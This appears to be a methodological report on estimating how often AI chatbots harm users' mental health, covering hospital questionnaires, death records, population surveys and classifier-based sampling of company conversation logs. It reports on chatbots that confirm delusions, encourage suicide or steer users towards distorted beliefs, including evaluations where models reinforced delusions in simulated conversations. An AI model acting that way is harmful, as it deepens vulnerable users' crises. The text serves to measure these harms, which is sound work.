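A *module* is a short set of questions that hospitals add to their usual records. The module below would run in a random sample of hospitals, like the sample NEISS uses.

A visit should trigger the questions automatically if the reason is self-harm, suicidal thoughts, an overdose that was not clearly accidental, a crisis in an eating disorder, or new or worsening delusions, hallucinations or mania. Staff should also question a random 1 in 50 patients who come for other reasons, such as a broken wrist. Their answers would show how common chatbot use is among patients who are not in a mental health crisis.

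| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| 1. "In the past 30 days, have you used an AI chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Character.AI?" | Yes; no; prefers not to say |
| 2. "Did you talk to it about your feelings, about hurting yourself, or about anything connected with why you are here today?" | Yes; no; prefers not to say |
| 3. "What did you tell it, and what did it reply?" | The patient's own words |
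| 4. "After talking to it, did you feel better, worse or about the same?" | Better; worse; the same; not sure |
| 5. "May a researcher contact you in the next few weeks?" | Yes; no |

Patients who answer no to either of the first two questions go straight to the last one.

Diel and colleagues asked, "have you used an AI chatbot to consult it about mental health?" They avoided the term "large language model" because some patients would not know it. But a man who believes that ChatGPT has given him a secret mission may not think he consulted it about his mental health, so the second question also covers anything connected with the visit. The fourth lets patients report benefit as well as harm, and half of them should hear "worse" before "better" in case the order affects their answers.

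The form also needs a "not asked" box with space for the reason. Without it, analysts can't tell a patient who doesn't use chatbots from one the nurse didn't ask.

The nurse or social worker who assesses suicide risk is well placed to ask the module's questions, in private and once the patient is medically stable. Teenagers may prefer to answer on a tablet. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which only about one in six young people who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot had told a parent, doctor or other trusted adult. If a patient is too confused to answer, staff should try again before discharge. Lindo's audit excluded people with acute psychosis, but this module must include them because they are among the patients it is meant to find.

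Two coders should then read the answers to the third question independently and apply the written case definition. They should report both their raw percentage agreement and their agreement beyond chance. When two psychologists coded the comments from the Essen patients, they agreed 97.4% of the time, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.67. Most comments did not fit most categories, so the coders often agreed by leaving the same category blank.

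Researchers should try to interview every patient whose answers suggest a case, ideally within a month. Shah and Morrin recommend asking which chatbots a patient uses, why, how often, and how the use affects work and relationships. The interviewer should also establish the order of events and ask about drugs, lost sleep and recent upheavals. Researchers also need to interview random samples of patients who answered no and patients who weren't asked, to find cases the module missed.

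Reading a patient's chat history requires separate consent. Vanderbilt's ethics board and the Danish region's legal office let researchers search medical notes without asking each patient, but chat logs aren't part of the medical record and may contain far more private material. A researcher who isn't treating the patient should ask for the logs during the follow-back interview, not in the emergency department. The patient should be able to limit the dates, remove passages before sharing the file and withdraw it later. If the patient removes anything, the researcher should record the gap.

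Asking a parent for consent could reveal chatbot use that a teenager has kept secret. Researchers should therefore talk to the teenager first and, where the law requires a parent's permission, let the teenager decide whether to go ahead.

*Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* (López González) describes a planned study at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, that would compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records. The study could show whether patients describe their conversations accurately enough for a module like this one to rely on their accounts.

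### From 40 cases to a national estimate

Suppose the module runs for three months in 100 hospitals, drawn at random from 5,000. Each hospital has a weight of 5,000 / 100 = 50. If the hospitals together record 40 cases, the national estimate is 40 × 50 = 2,000 cases. In practice, weights would vary with hospital size, as they do in NEISS.

If the 40 cases had occurred independently of one another, the standard error would be √40 × 50, or about 320. But cases cluster, because some hospitals serve more people at risk and some have staff who take a particular interest in chatbots. Suppose they are distributed like this:

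| Cases at the hospital | Hospitals | Total cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 |
| **All** | **100** | **40** |

The average is 0.4 cases per hospital, and the squared differences from it add up to 114. The standard error of the national estimate is:

50 × √(100/99 × 114) ≈ 537

The coefficient of variation is 537 / 2,000, or 27%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 950 to 3,050. Clustering makes the standard error 1.7 times as large. The hospital with eight cases contributes 400 of the 2,000. If the sample had included a hospital with no cases instead, the estimate would have been 1,600.

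The next step is to correct for patients whom staff did not ask. Suppose 10,000 patients in the sample met the triggers and staff asked 6,000 of them, finding 40 cases. If the other 4,000 were equally likely to be cases, the sample contained about 67 cases (40 / 0.6), and the national estimate rises to 3,300. The estimate would be 4,700 if they were twice as likely, perhaps because staff skipped the most disturbed patients, and 2,700 if they were half as likely.

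This correction also prevents a change in the share of patients asked from looking like a change in the number of cases. Suppose that a year later staff ask 90% of eligible patients and record 60 cases. The uncorrected estimate rises from 2,000 to 3,000, but the corrected estimate stays at about 3,300 (60 / 0.9 × 50). The Danish and Vanderbilt teams couldn't make this adjustment because nobody had recorded which patients staff had asked.

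Some patients will tell staff that no chatbot played a part when one did. Suppose 5,700 of the 6,000 patients asked say no. If researchers interview a random 500 of those 5,700 and find two cases, they can estimate about 23 missed cases among all 5,700.

| Step | Cases in the sample | National estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded by staff | 40 | 2,000 |
| After correcting for patients not asked | 67 | 3,300 |
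| After also correcting for wrong "no" answers | 105 | 5,200 |

The last step is based on only two cases. Because of the uncertainty in that number alone, the national estimate could be anywhere between about 3,600 and 10,200. The interviews would also be hard to complete. At the 11% completion rate of NEISS follow-back investigations, researchers would have to select more than 4,500 of the 5,700 patients to get 500 interviews. Asking permission in the hospital might improve the rate, but patients with something to hide may be the least likely to agree.

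### Death records

Nurses can't interview people who die before reaching hospital. The best US source on these deaths is the National Violent Death Reporting System (NVDRS), which the CDC runs with the states. According to Forsberg and colleagues, state staff identify violent deaths, including suicides, from death certificates or coroners' files. A trained abstractor combines these with the police report, enters the circumstances in a web-based form and writes a short narrative. The state removes identifying details before sending the record to the CDC.

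The National Violent Death Reporting System (NVDRS) started with six states in 2003, and 2022 was the first year in which data from all 50 met its standards. It collected information on 74,148 deaths that year, about 45,000 of them suicides. Because the NVDRS tries to include every violent death, its totals have no sampling error in most states, but California, Florida and Texas supplied data only from counties with about two thirds of their populations.

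The delay is a serious drawback. The report on deaths in 2022 appeared in 2025, and ChatGPT was public for only the last month of 2022. At that pace, the report on deaths in 2026 would come out in 2029. States send in records continuously, so the CDC could publish provisional counts sooner.

Eligible researchers can apply for access to individual records, so they could search the narratives for chatbot terms without waiting for a new field. But they would face the same problem as the Danish team, because the search would find only cases where an investigator had mentioned a chatbot.

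A dedicated field would need at least four possible answers: nobody examined the person's devices, investigators found no relevant conversation, they found a conversation about suicide, or they found one in which the chatbot encouraged it. The CDC would have to define these answers, add them to the software and train abstractors in the 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. Its injury centre, which lost staff in the 2025 cuts, would have to do this work.

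Getting police and coroners to look at a dead person's conversations with AI would be harder. They would need access to a locked phone or an online account, time to read what may be months of conversations, and a reason to do so when the cause of death is already clear. The records gave no circumstances for 16.5% of suicides in 2022, even without this extra work.

Suppose investigators examine devices in 9,000 of 45,000 suicides and find that a chatbot encouraged suicide in 90. That is 0.2% of all the suicides but 1% of those they examined. The 0.2% figure is correct only if no chatbot encouraged suicide in the other 36,000 cases. The 1% figure may be too high, because investigators probably examine devices more often when a relative already suspects a chatbot.

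A better approach would be to select 1,000 suicides at random and pay for a full examination of each. If ten examinations revealed such a conversation, the estimate would be 1%, or 450 deaths a year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 220 to 820. Locked phones and families who refuse would leave some examinations incomplete, but analysts would know how many. The estimate would cover all deaths that followed such conversations, whether or not a chatbot caused them.

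### People and harms outside the records

Hospital and clinic records might miss people harmed by chatbots, because many people who confide in chatbots are not in touch with a doctor. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, 184 young people had sought mental health advice from a chatbot and answered the follow-up questions. Of these, 130 had not talked to a doctor about their mental health in the previous six months.

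A sample of clinics would reach some people who never go to an emergency department, including many with delusions or eating disorders. The Essen questionnaire is a good model, because every new patient receives it before seeing a clinician. But it reaches only people who seek treatment, and someone in early psychosis may not think anything is wrong, particularly if a chatbot keeps agreeing with them.

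Other harms are not medical. A man might leave his wife on a chatbot's advice, or a teenager might stop seeing friends because she prefers her AI companion. Neither is injured, and neither necessarily has a diagnosis, so no hospital visit would trigger the module.

Medical records can also miss a chatbot's role when its user harms someone else. A forensic psychiatrist quoted by Becker's Behavioral Health had evaluated about 30 people charged with violent felonies in one year, and said that chatbot use had intensified the delusions of two of them before the crimes. The victims' hospital records would describe their wounds but not the attackers' chatbot use. If a victim died, the NVDRS would collect the police report, so any field it adds for chatbot use should cover suspects as well as victims.

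## Asking a random sample of the public

A survey can reach people who never tell a doctor about a chatbot, as well as people whose harm isn't medical. It can also estimate how many people use chatbots and for what, which analysts need to turn a count of harms into a rate. But serious harm is rare, so if even a small share of unharmed respondents report it by mistake, their answers can outnumber the true reports.

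### How an address-recruited panel works

Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, keeps a panel of adults who have agreed to take surveys regularly. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how the panel works. Since 2018, Pew has drawn households at random from the US Postal Service's list of addresses, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. It sends each household a letter with a reward in advance and selects the adult whose birthday comes next, which stops households from putting forward whoever likes surveys most.

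For its AI survey of 17–23 February 2026, Pew invited 5,854 panel members, and 5,119 took part, a response rate of 87%. That rate ignores everyone lost earlier. Only 12% of those approached answered the recruitment survey, 74% of the people then invited to the panel agreed to join, and 40% of those who joined were still active in February:

12% × 74% × 40% × 87% ≈ 3%

Pew weights the respondents to match the population in age, sex, education, race, religion, party, internet use and several other characteristics. This corrects for a shortage of young men, for example, but not for young men in a mental health crisis being less likely to answer than other young men. The survey also leaves out people under 18 and people living in institutions.

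| February 2026 | Share of US adults | Share of chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Use a chatbot | 49% | – |
| Use one at least daily | 24% | 49% |
| Use one for emotional support or advice | 10% | 20% |
| Use one for companionship | 4% | 8% |

The margin of error is 1.6 percentage points for all adults and 2.2 for chatbot users. Some people use chatbots for both support and companionship, so adding the last two rows counts them twice. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature, gives a combined figure of 14%, apparently by adding them. The correct figure is between 10% and 14%.

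Small differences in wording also affect the results. A week after Pew's survey, the health-policy organisation KFF began a poll in which 16% of adults said they had used AI in the past year for mental health information or advice. Someone who had looked up the side effects of an antidepressant could say yes to KFF and no to Pew. Results vary even more when researchers don't sample at random. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites studies with rates ranging from 5% of a group of US students to 49% of adults with a past or present mental health condition.

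An agency has to keep its question wording the same to track exposure over time. In 2024, Pew asked adults whether they had "ever used" a chatbot, and 33% said they had. In 2026 it asked whether they "ever use" one, and 49% said they did. The newer wording leaves out people who tried a chatbot once and stopped, so use may have grown by more than these figures show.

### Opinions about harm and experiences of harm

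In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults whether chatbots do more to hurt or to help people who use them for support. For loneliness, 39% said they do more to hurt and 19% said they do more to help. For depression, the figures were 36% and 17% (*Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*).

These are opinions, which people can hold without having used a chatbot. Among adults aged 65 and over, 32% thought that chatbots do more to hurt lonely people than to help them, although only 23% of that age group use one. A widely reported lawsuit could raise such figures without anyone else being harmed.

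Other surveys ask people what happened to them. In Pew's February survey, 9% of chatbot users said that using chatbots hurt their happiness, and 16% said it helped. When asked about their relationships with other people, 15% said it hurt and 13% said it helped. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a US survey from May in which 39% of users said they were growing too dependent on chatbots for answers, and 22% said they had felt manipulated. Mild harms like these are common enough for an ordinary poll to measure, at least as users perceive them.

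Reports of severe harm are harder to believe. Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* describes a late 2025 poll of 2,000 people aged 16 and over, of whom 37% had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. Of those users, 11% said it had triggered or worsened symptoms of psychosis, such as hallucinations or delusions, and 9% said it had triggered self-harm or suicidal thoughts.

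Taken literally, the first of these figures means that chatbots had triggered or worsened psychotic symptoms in 4% of UK adults (37% × 11%). The share of users who said chatbots had made them more anxious or depressed was also 11%. Psychosis is much rarer than anxiety or depression, so the match suggests that many respondents misunderstood the question or ticked boxes carelessly.

### What volunteers can tell researchers

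*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed accounts that people had sent to the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. The group received 137 accounts from users and 100 from relatives, partners, friends and others. After the researchers removed duplicates and answers with too little detail, 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand accounts remained.

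Pairs of raters with clinical experience read each account, and a third rater settled disagreements. They found delusions in 102 of the 185 accounts (55.1%). They also found social isolation in 56.8% of the accounts, admission to hospital in 21.1% and job loss in 16.8%. Four accounts described a death by suicide. Raters agreed only moderately on whether delusions were present (Cohen's kappa 0.52), because short accounts often didn't show how firmly someone held a belief.

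The 55.1% is a share of the people who wrote in. Suppose that among 1 million users, 1,000 develop delusions and 20,000 become dependent on a chatbot. If the form receives accounts of 10% of the first group and 0.4% of the second, it will collect 100 accounts of delusions and 80 of dependence. Delusions would then make up 56% of the accounts but less than 5% of the harms, and would affect only 0.1% of users. Morrin and colleagues make no claim about prevalence and describe their work as preliminary signal detection.

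The form also affected the results. Relatives could tick boxes for "Psychosis" and "Delusions", but the form had no question for them about earlier diagnoses. As a result, 54.7% of first-hand accounts mention a previous psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 8.9% of second-hand ones, and the combined figure of 32.4% is too low.

A second volunteer study may not provide independent confirmation either. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chat logs of 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them. It recruited them through social media, public announcements, word of mouth and the Human Line Project, so some of the same people may be in both studies. The logs show how harmful conversations develop. A random sample of the public would probably include too few cases to show this.

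### Five true cases and 51 false ones

Suppose chatbots seriously harm 1 in 1,000 adults in a year. A survey the size of Pew's (5,119 respondents) would include about five of the people harmed. If 1% of the other 5,114 respondents wrongly reported such a harm, they would add about 51 false cases. The survey would find about 56 cases, or 1.1% of respondents, which is 11 times the true rate.

Unreported harms can't offset these false reports, because only five people could fail to report a real harm, while more than 5,000 could report one that didn't happen. Even if all five stayed silent, the survey's estimate would still be 1%.

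The false cases also make trends hard to detect. If the true prevalence doubled to 0.2%, the number of reported cases would rise from 56 to 61, a difference that chance could easily produce.

An error rate of 1% is not especially pessimistic. For *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux surveyed about 1,000 young Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They removed 44 people, or 4.4%, for failing at least one of two attention checks.

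Attentive people can also give misleading answers. Among the 605 AI users with a low score for psychosis risk, 4.6% agreed that "AI is being used to secretly monitor me specifically". Some of them may have been thinking of targeted advertising.

Even without false reports, five cases are too few for a useful estimate. The number of respondents needed is:

*n* = (1 − *p*) / (*p* × *c*²)

*p* is the true prevalence and *c* is the coefficient of variation the analyst will accept. For a prevalence of 0.1% and a coefficient of 20%, the required sample is 0.999 / (0.001 × 0.04), or about 25,000 people, of whom 25 would be cases.

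That assumes a simple random sample. Pew's margin of 1.6 points is wider than the 1.4 points that a simple random sample of 5,119 would give, partly because Pew weights some respondents more heavily than others. With the same loss of precision, the survey would need about 36% more respondents.

| True prevalence | Respondents needed | With Pew's loss of precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,500 | 3,400 |
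| 0.1% | 25,000 | 34,000 |
| 0.01% | 250,000 | 340,000 |

Pew pays each respondent $5 to $15, so paying 34,000 people would cost $170,000 to $510,000. At a cumulative response rate of 3%, the agency would have to approach more than a million households.

A sample of 25,000 would still be too small for most year-to-year comparisons. If the true prevalence rose by half, the number of true cases in the sample would rise from 25 to about 37, and that increase could be due to chance. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't reduce the share of false reports. With 25,000 respondents and a 1% error rate, the survey would find 275 cases, 250 of them false.

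### The dispute over defensive gun use

American researchers have argued since the 1990s about how often people use guns to defend themselves against criminals. Gary Kleck and Marc Gertz surveyed 4,997 people by telephone and estimated up to 2.5 million defensive uses a year. The National Crime Victimization Survey, a government survey of about 100,000 people, implied 116,398. The National Research Council's review *Firearms and Violence* (2005) compares the two surveys.

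Hemenway's *Survey research and self-defense gun use* points out that the higher estimate rested on the 1.33% of respondents who reported a defensive gun use. That is about 66 people, whereas the government's figure would correspond to about three by the same conversion. About 63 people who misremembered, exaggerated or misunderstood the question could therefore account for the whole gap. *Defensive Gun Uses*, which analyses another national telephone survey, adds that a few false reports can produce a large overestimate even if everyone who really used a gun defensively conceals it.

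Another reason to doubt the higher figure is that 2.5 million is almost twice the estimated 1.3 million crimes committed with a gun each year, as *The gun debate's new mythical number* notes. A chatbot survey also needs to be checked against outside data. If it implies that chatbots sent more people to hospital for self-harm than hospitals treated for self-harm from all causes, its estimate must be wrong.

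Kleck has not accepted the criticism. He told The Trace (2022) that people are unlikely to tell a government interviewer that they pointed a gun at someone, because they might get into legal trouble. Hemenway replied that he had never heard of a prosecution arising from the crime survey. Kleck could be right that the official figure is too low, but that wouldn't make 2.5 million correct. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, judged that estimate "not plausible".

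### Reducing false reports

In the crime survey, unlike the telephone survey, interviewers first ask whether the person has been the victim of particular crimes in the past six months, and ask about self-defence only if the answer is yes. This gives people who have nothing to report fewer chances to answer yes by mistake.

A chatbot survey could use *two-stage screening* in a similar way. A short questionnaire would ask everyone about chatbot use and about specific events, such as an injury or a hospital visit. Trained interviewers would then call everyone who reported both, establish the dates and apply the case definition. Suppose they reject 95% of the false cases but also, by mistake, 10% of the true ones:

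| 25,000 respondents | True cases | False cases | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the questionnaire | 25 | 250 | 1.1% |
| After the interviews | 22 or 23 | 12 or 13 | 0.14% |

The estimate is much closer to the true 0.1%, but a third of the remaining cases are false. Researchers would also have to interview 275 people, some of whom would refuse. If the true cases refuse more often than the false ones, the estimate will be too low. Screening also misses people who were harmed but don't mention any of the listed events, so researchers would have to interview a random sample of the people screened out, as with the hospital module.

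Respondents also misdate events, often placing a bad month from two years ago in the past year. A panel can limit this by asking only about the time since the previous interview, which researchers call *bounded recall*. An interviewer who has last August's answers can check whether a crisis reported in February is new. But a six-month period contains half as many cases as a year, so a single survey would need 50,000 respondents for the same precision. Interviewing the same 25,000 people twice a year would also work, although more of them would drop out.

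### Oversampling heavy users and teenagers

*Oversampling* means giving a group a higher chance of selection, then giving its answers less weight to compensate. Pew did this in its February survey by inviting every Asian American on its panel. A chatbot survey could oversample people who said in an earlier wave that they used a chatbot every day.

Buck and Maheux's results give some support for this. Of the people who used AI several times a day, 47% had an elevated score for psychosis risk, compared with 26% of less frequent users. But 78% of the people with elevated scores were not frequent users, so a survey restricted to frequent users would miss most of them.

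Oversampling daily users can add cases without making the national estimate much more precise. Daily users make up 24% of adults. If 60% of harms happen to them and they make up half of a 25,000-person sample, the survey would find about 38 cases instead of 25, giving interviewers more cases to investigate. But the coefficient of variation would fall only from 20% to 19%, because the few cases among other people would have larger weights and add more uncertainty.

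Teenagers have to be sampled separately because panels like Pew's cover only adults. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* recruited people aged 12 to 21 through two panels of randomly selected US households. A later survey by McBain and colleagues had 1,009 respondents from a dedicated youth panel, according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). That was enough to estimate that 19.2% had sought mental health advice from a chatbot, but if serious harm had a prevalence of 0.1%, a sample of that size would be expected to contain only about one case.

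### People who do not recognise the harm

A survey that asks people whether a chatbot "hurt" them will miss some of the worst delusions, because a man who believes ChatGPT has given him a secret mission may say it changed his life for the better.

The questionnaire can include questions about things a respondent would notice without seeing them as symptoms. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists compulsive use, disturbed sleep and withdrawal from other people among the less obvious harms, and notes that they may come before a crisis. Researchers could ask how many hours the respondent slept last night, how late they were talking to the chatbot, and when they last spent time with a friend. New parents and shift workers also sleep badly, so researchers can use the answers to select people for an interview, but not to identify cases.

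Relatives may notice problems that the person doesn't. In the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed, raters found that the person didn't recognise their beliefs as a problem (a loss of insight) in 60.0% of second-hand accounts but only 22.1% of first-hand ones. The people described in second-hand accounts may also have been more seriously ill.

Relatives know much less about the conversations. A chatbot encouraging harm was described in 1.1% of second-hand accounts, compared with 21.1% of first-hand accounts. Many users keep their chatbot use private, including most of the young people in McBain and colleagues' survey who had sought mental health advice. CIP's *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities*, an international survey, found that people with more delusional thinking were more likely to hide the extent of their AI use from family and therapists (correlation 0.42). A relative's report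 that no harm occurred is therefore weak evidence that none did.

Asking vaguely about other people can also make a harm seem more common than it is. In the CIP survey, nearly 60% of respondents said they knew someone who had shared or shown signs of a deeply concerning experience with a chatbot. If each respondent knows 100 people, a prevalence of 0.9% would produce that result (1 − 0.991¹⁰⁰ ≈ 60%). Several respondents could be describing the same person.

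To avoid this and to calculate weights, the survey should ask each respondent about one particular person, such as the adult in the household with the next birthday. But this method leaves out people who live alone, and someone who has withdrawn from family and friends may well live alone.

Some people recognise the harm only after they recover. A panel survey can ask the same people again a year later, including about the time before their last interview, and analysts can then revise the earlier year's estimate. The revised figure would probably still be too low, because people who are still unwell may have stopped answering by then.

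## Sampling conversations inside the companies

AI companies store their users' conversations, so they can look for distress and unsafe replies without relying on users to notice or report them. They can also cover far more people than a survey can. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rates based on their users' conversations, but neither followed those users to find out who came to harm.

### OpenAI's weekly rates

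The best-known figures are in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which the company published that October:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some users belong in more than one row, so adding the rows would count them more than once.

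OpenAI calls these initial estimates and warns that they may change materially as its definitions, methods and users change. It notes that small differences in measurement can greatly affect the results because the conversations are so rare. It also acknowledges that its software has to raise some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases.

The announcement gives no sample size, margin of error or error rates for the software. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether 0.15% is the share of users the software flagged or an estimate that OpenAI corrected for the software's mistakes.

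These rates describe what users wrote, not how ChatGPT replied. OpenAI separately estimated that new safeguards and an updated model had cut by 65% the rate of replies that fell short of its guidelines on suicide and self-harm. It did not publish the rate before or after the changes.

OpenAI's test scores don't provide the missing rate. The updated model met the guidelines in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. The company built tests like this around cases its models handled badly, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says their error rates do not represent average use.

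OpenAI does not appear to have updated its prevalence figures in 2026. Its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents another set of test conversations and puts ChatGPT's users at more than a billion a week. At that scale, an error of 0.01 percentage points in a prevalence estimate represents more than 100,000 people.

OpenAI's first report on teenagers, published in October 2026, covers how much they use ChatGPT. According to a Reuters story summarised in Chinese by 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), teenagers averaged less than 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours at a stretch. In nearly half of the conversations with a break reminder, the user paused or stopped within five minutes of the reminder. OpenAI presents this as evidence that its measures work, but some of those users would have stopped anyway. Comparing these conversations with similar ones that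 had no reminder would show how many.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also given an outside evaluator, the AI research organisation Transluce, anonymised information about how people discuss mental health with their chatbots, ChatGPT and Claude. Transluce used it to make 157 simulated users more realistic, then generated more than 50,000 conversations between them and 77 versions of AI models. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the relevant conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o and two other older models. Many of the simulated users were designed to be difficult cases, so these percentages can't be used to estimate how often this happens among the public.

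### Anthropic's 1.5 million conversations

Anthropic has published more detail about its method. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied what they call *disempowerment*, in which a chatbot leads someone towards false beliefs, or towards judgements and actions that don't reflect their own values. They randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from one week of consumer use of Claude in December 2025.

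A small AI model discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model then rated these from "none" to "severe" on several scales. It also checked for signs that a user had already adopted a false belief or acted against their own values.

| What the software looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort reality, such as confirming a delusion or inventing information | 0.076% |
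| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | about 0.3% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |

Anthropic's first figure is a share of conversations, based on what the chatbot did. OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis or mania is a share of weekly users, based on what they wrote, so the two figures measure different things even though they are close.

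The last two rows come closest to measuring harm. Some users ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of beliefs the chatbot had supported. Others sent messages it had drafted and told it they regretted doing so. The software could detect these cases only if the user mentioned them in the same conversation, so the researchers think their estimates are probably too low.

The estimates could also be too high, because at such low rates even infrequent false alarms can inflate them substantially. The 0.048% represents about 720 conversations. If the classifier had wrongly identified a distorted belief in 0.65% of the 110,233 conversations, those errors alone would account for all 720. Sharma and colleagues refined this classifier on a few positive examples. They argue that if it were prone to false alarms, it would have produced many obvious mistakes when they searched for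 those examples. That makes a very inaccurate classifier unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a false-alarm rate below 1%.

In a more formal test of the main scales, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, giving 350 ratings. The software matched 74% of these ratings exactly and came within one level on 96%. The 96% figure is little help in judging the rate of severe cases, because it counts a "moderate" conversation rated "severe" as a success. In a separate test, the small screening model discarded 12% of the conversations that the larger model rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

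The published 95% confidence interval for adopted beliefs, 0.045% to 0.052%, reflects only random sampling error, not the software's classification mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that their classifiers are imperfect and caution against treating the rates as precise. The results also cover only one company's users, and the software assessed each conversation in isolation.

User ratings would not have revealed the problem either. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those in which the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

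Neither company reports what happened to people later. A user who stops writing may have recovered, switched to another chatbot, gone into hospital or died. A company could invite random samples of users, with and without worrying conversations, to an interview a month later, though those who fared worst might not reply.

### From a random draw to an estimate

A company that wants to measure prevalence can use a four-step process:

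1. **Draw users at random** from everyone active in a given week, and take all their conversations from that week. Drawing conversations instead would give someone who had 20 of them 20 times the chance of someone who had one.
2. **Score each user's conversations with software**, known as a *classifier*.
3. **Have trained people read a random subsample** and apply the written case definition, without seeing the scores.
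4. **Estimate the rate** from their judgements, or *labels*, and the chance that each user had of being read.

Software can cover a million users, and human labels show how often it is wrong. To get those labels, the company needs a lawful way to let people read private conversations. Sharma and colleagues viewed no user data without permission, and they chose the conversations for human rating from those on which users had submitted feedback.

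### Why most flags can be wrong

A classifier's *sensitivity* is the share of real cases that it flags. Its *specificity* is the share of other users that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose 0.15% of 1 million users, or 1,500 people, write about suicidal plans in a given week. With a sensitivity of 90%, the classifier flags 1,350 of them. The number of false flags depends on how it handles the other 998,500 users:

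| Specificity | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 1,350 | 100 | 93% |
| 99.9% | 1,350 | 999 | 57% |
| 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |

Even with a specificity of 99%, seven out of eight of a classifier's flags would be wrong. It would flag 1.1% of users, more than seven times the true rate. At the same specificity, a larger share of flags would be false for rarer signs. At a prevalence of 0.07%, OpenAI's figure for psychosis or mania, only 39% of flags would be correct even with a specificity of 99.9%.

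The false flags would include people who are not in danger but use similar words, such as a novelist writing a suicide scene, a nurse revising for an exam or a woman worried about her brother.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If analysts know a classifier's error rates, they can correct the share of users it flags. The standard formula is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists developed for medical screening tests:

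true prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a specificity of 99.9%, the classifier in the example flags 2,349 of 1 million users, or 0.235%. The formula recovers the correct answer:

(0.00235 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) ≈ 0.0015, or 0.15%

The numerator subtracts the expected false flags, and the denominator makes up for missed cases. At low prevalence, the correction subtracts one small number from another, so a tiny error in the specificity can ruin the result. The table shows what the formula gives for the same 0.235% when analysts assume other values:

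| Assumed specificity | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.26% |
| 99.95% | 0.21% |
| 99.9% | 0.15% |
| 99.8% | 0.04% |
| 99.7% | −0.07% |

A negative prevalence is impossible, so a negative estimate means that the assumed specificity is too low or that the share flagged was unusually low by chance. Errors in the assumed sensitivity matter much less. Raising it from 80% to 95% lowers the estimate only from 0.17% to 0.14%.

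People must read a great many conversations to measure specificity precisely enough. Suppose they read the conversations of 5,000 users who are not cases, and the classifier has wrongly flagged five of those users. The estimated specificity is 99.9%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 99.77% to 99.97%. With the rest of the calculation unchanged, the corrected prevalence could be from almost zero to 0.23%.

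The readers must also check ordinary users' conversations, not just difficult examples. Sharma and colleagues deliberately included many conversations that the software had rated severe, a sensible way to test it on rare cases. But analysts can learn little from the resulting 74% agreement about how often the software makes mistakes in everyday conversations, so they can't put it into the formula.

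The same problem makes OpenAI's figures less reliable. If 0.15% were the share of users flagged, uncorrected for classifier errors, and the sensitivity were 90%, a specificity of 99.9% would imply a true rate of about 0.06%. A specificity of 99.85% would imply that nobody had written about suicidal plans, which is clearly false. A rate from a classifier whose errors are unknown doesn't belong in the top tier of evidence, where Mengesha and colleagues place platforms' transparency reports as direct measurements, alongside vehicle crash filings.

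### Human labels in every score group

A better method is for the company to divide the sampled users into strata by classifier score, have people read the conversations of randomly selected users from each stratum, and base the estimate on what the readers find. NEISS uses the same method to sample hospitals, which it stratifies by size.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, the study of 19 users' chat logs, for example, used a language model to score from 0 to 10 how well each of 391,562 messages matched each of 28 descriptions. For most descriptions, the researchers counted a score of 7 or more as a match, but for those about harm they required at least 9. A higher cut-off produces fewer false alarms but misses more cases. Sampling from every stratum avoids the need to choose a cut-off, because people check some users at every score.

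In the invented example below, each of 1 million randomly chosen users has one score for the week, and people read the conversations of 10,000 of these users.

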